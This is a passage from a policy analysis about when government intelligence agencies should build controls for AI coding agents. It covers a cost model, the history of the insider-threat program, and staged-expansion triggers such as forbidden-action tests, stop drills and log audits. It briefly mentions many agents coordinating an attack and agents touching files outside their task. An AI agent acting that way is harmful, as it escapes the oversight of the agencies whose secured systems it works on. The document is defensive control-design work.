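An agency can compare the costs of acting early and waiting. Suppose it takes 4,000 staff hours to build a control, such as separate identities for agents. If the agency builds it now, there is an even chance that the technology will change so much that staff have to build it again. The expected cost is:

4,000 + (0.5 × 4,000) = 6,000 hours

If the agency waits, it knows enough to build the control correctly the first time, but staff must spend 20 hours adapting each workspace that already exists. For *n* workspaces, the cost is:

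4,000 + 20*n* hours

Acting early and waiting take the same number of hours at 100 workspaces. Above that number, acting early takes less work, even before counting any harm from incidents. The comparison depends on how many workspaces the agency will have when it finally acts. An agency with 50 today is below the threshold, but if the number doubled every six months, it would have 200 in a year, and adding the controls then would take 8,000 hours.

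These figures are invented, and the result changes considerably with the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the model | Acting early is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| None | 100 workspaces |
| A 10% chance of having to rebuild | 20 |
| A 90% chance of having to rebuild | 180 |
| A rebuild also means spending 20 hours on each workspace | 200 |
| Templates cut the cost of adapting a workspace to 1 hour | 2,000 |
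| Building first makes 50 developers wait eight weeks for agents that would save each of them 3 hours a week | 160 |
| Waiting adds a 5% chance of an incident that takes 20,000 hours to repair | 50 |

Some controls are more likely to need rebuilding than others. An agency will probably need protected logs and a way to cancel an agent's access whichever models it uses, so the 10% row is a reasonable guide for those. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may need replacing as attacks change, so it is closer to the 90% row. An agency could therefore build the lasting controls first and keep the others cheap and simple.

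The templates row matters most for Weatherford's argument. If Coder's templates work as well as he claims, an agency that already uses them could wait until it had nearly 2,000 workspaces. An agency whose developers set up each workspace by hand has a much stronger reason to act soon.

The model can't sensibly measure every incident in staff hours. Exposing a source could get someone killed, and assigning staff hours to that harm would give a false sense of precision. For controls that prevent such harm, an agency should decide how much risk it will accept before it compares costs.

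### How long the insider-threat rules took

The IC has added controls to working systems before. In 2010, WikiLeaks published classified material that Chelsea Manning, an Army private, had copied from government networks. President Obama responded on 7 October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required every agency that used classified networks to set up a program for detecting insiders who misuse their access.

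The text appears in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). A task force had one year to issue binding minimum standards. Under the policy that followed, agencies had 180 days to establish their programs, which had to monitor what users did on classified networks. If the task force and the agencies had used all the time allowed, the programs would have existed by about April 2013.

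That spring, Edward Snowden began work as a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, where he downloaded tens of thousands of highly classified documents. Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) reports that the NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software there, although other government sites had begun installing such software well before he arrived. TIME's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site* reports that officials blamed a lack of bandwidth. The software might not have stopped him, since he was a systems administrator with unusual access, but the agency had not yet installed a control it considered necessary at a site that needed it.

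Congress set a deadline of October 2013 for working detection systems, then gave agencies another year after they reported that they were far from ready, according to Security Magazine. The Defense Department issued its directive on 30 September 2014, almost three years after the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Program May Not Be Ready by 2017* (2014). GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015) covered a selection of the department's components and found that they had only begun to adopt the minimum standards by June 2015.

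The government then aimed for full programs by December 2016. Only a handful of the more than 90 agencies the task force was helping met that deadline, according to Federal News Network's *Same obstacles plague small and large agencies*. So even the fastest took roughly five years. If agencies built controls for coding agents twice as fast, starting from NSPM-11 in June 2026, the first would finish around the start of 2029.

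The delay partly supports Weatherford's claim about adding controls later. Aftergood wrote in *“Insider Threat” Program Lags Behind Schedule* (2015) that most agencies' computer systems were not well suited to continuous checks on staff and were difficult and expensive to adapt. But officials also blamed organisational culture, legal questions and a lack of resources, according to Federal News Network's *A long path ahead on security clearance reform* (2015). An agency that started early would have faced these obstacles too.

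Agencies may make faster progress with coding agents than they did with monitoring employees. Employees have privacy rights and whistleblower protections that complicate monitoring, and these don't apply to software. An agency can also refuse to start an agent until its log works, but it could not realistically have suspended its whole staff until it had installed monitoring software. The intelligence agencies were also further ahead in dealing with insider threats than most of the government.

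The precedent also supports the case against building too much too soon. According to Federal News Network's *Agencies made 'significant progress' on insider threat*, the task force had written a new framework by 2018 because threats and technology had changed, and a seller of monitoring tools said some of the intelligence agencies' systems were due for replacement. The early systems were useful in the meantime, but agencies had to pay for them and then for their replacements.

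An early order is therefore of little use without money and a way to check that the controls work. The insider-threat order set deadlines, but agencies that missed them could keep using their networks. An agency could enforce a deadline for coding-agent controls by refusing to add more agents until the controls were ready.

### Growing in stages

Under staged expansion, an agency starts with a few agents that have narrow permissions. It adds agents or permissions only when the existing agents pass tests written beforehand. This lets the agency learn from real use, as Ratcliffe wants, while limiting how much it would have to repair if something went wrong.

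The cost model shows why this could work. Suppose the agency allows 50 workspaces while it learns, and the trial cuts the chance of a rebuild from 50% to 20%. Building the control then takes 4,000 hours, expected rebuilding adds 800, and adapting the workspaces adds 1,000. The total of 5,800 hours is slightly less than building the control first would take, and the agency gets some use from agents in the meantime. The saving is too small to decide the matter, and it would disappear if the trial taught the agency nothing.

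Government technology projects have often gone wrong by starting too big. During the insider-threat program, an expert quoted by Federal News Network advised agencies to "build small pilots that iterate" and to avoid large custom systems that are hard to change.

Even a small trial needs to start with separate identities, narrow permissions, protected logs and a way to stop agents. These controls address familiar risks, and the agency would need the logs to learn anything from the trial.

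Staff should increase either the number of agents or their permissions at each stage, not both, so they can tell which change caused a problem. Permissions may matter more than numbers, since fifty agents that can only propose code changes could do less damage than one that can merge them.

The following triggers could govern each expansion. The numbers are illustrative, and an agency should choose stricter ones for code that protects sources or controls access to classified files.

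| What staff test | Expand only if | Return to the previous stage if |
|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | Checking agents' changes takes no more than 80% of the available review hours for four weeks | The work exceeds the available hours for two weeks |
| Quality of review | Reviewers catch at least 24 of 30 planted flaws | They catch fewer than 18 |
| Limits on agents | None of 300 attempts at forbidden actions succeeds | An agent opens or changes files outside its task |
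| Stopping agents | Staff stop every session within five minutes in an unannounced drill | A drill fails |
| Records | Someone from another team can reconstruct five randomly chosen changes from the logs | Any agent's log has a gap |

If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below about 1%. That is weak evidence about kinds of attack nobody thought to include, so staff should add new kinds each time. A new model would have to pass the same tests.

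The authorizing official should decide whether the agents have passed the tests, because the head of a program that wants more agents has a reason to be lenient. If staff have not run the tests within a set time, say 30 days of a request to expand, the agency head should have to explain the delay. Without a deadline, the tests could become the kind of bureaucracy that NSPM-11 criticizes.

A small trial can miss problems that arise only among many agents. OpenAI probably would not have learned from ten agents how 1,200 could coordinate an attack. To reduce this risk, an agency could limit each expansion to three times the previous number of agents and first run the larger number on an isolated network with invented data.

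Expanding in stages need not be slow. Starting with 10 agents, an agency would need seven such expansions to reach about 22,000, enough to give each of 20,000 developers one agent. If each stage took three months, this would take 21 months. If staff automated most of the tests and finished each stage in six weeks, it would take about ten months.
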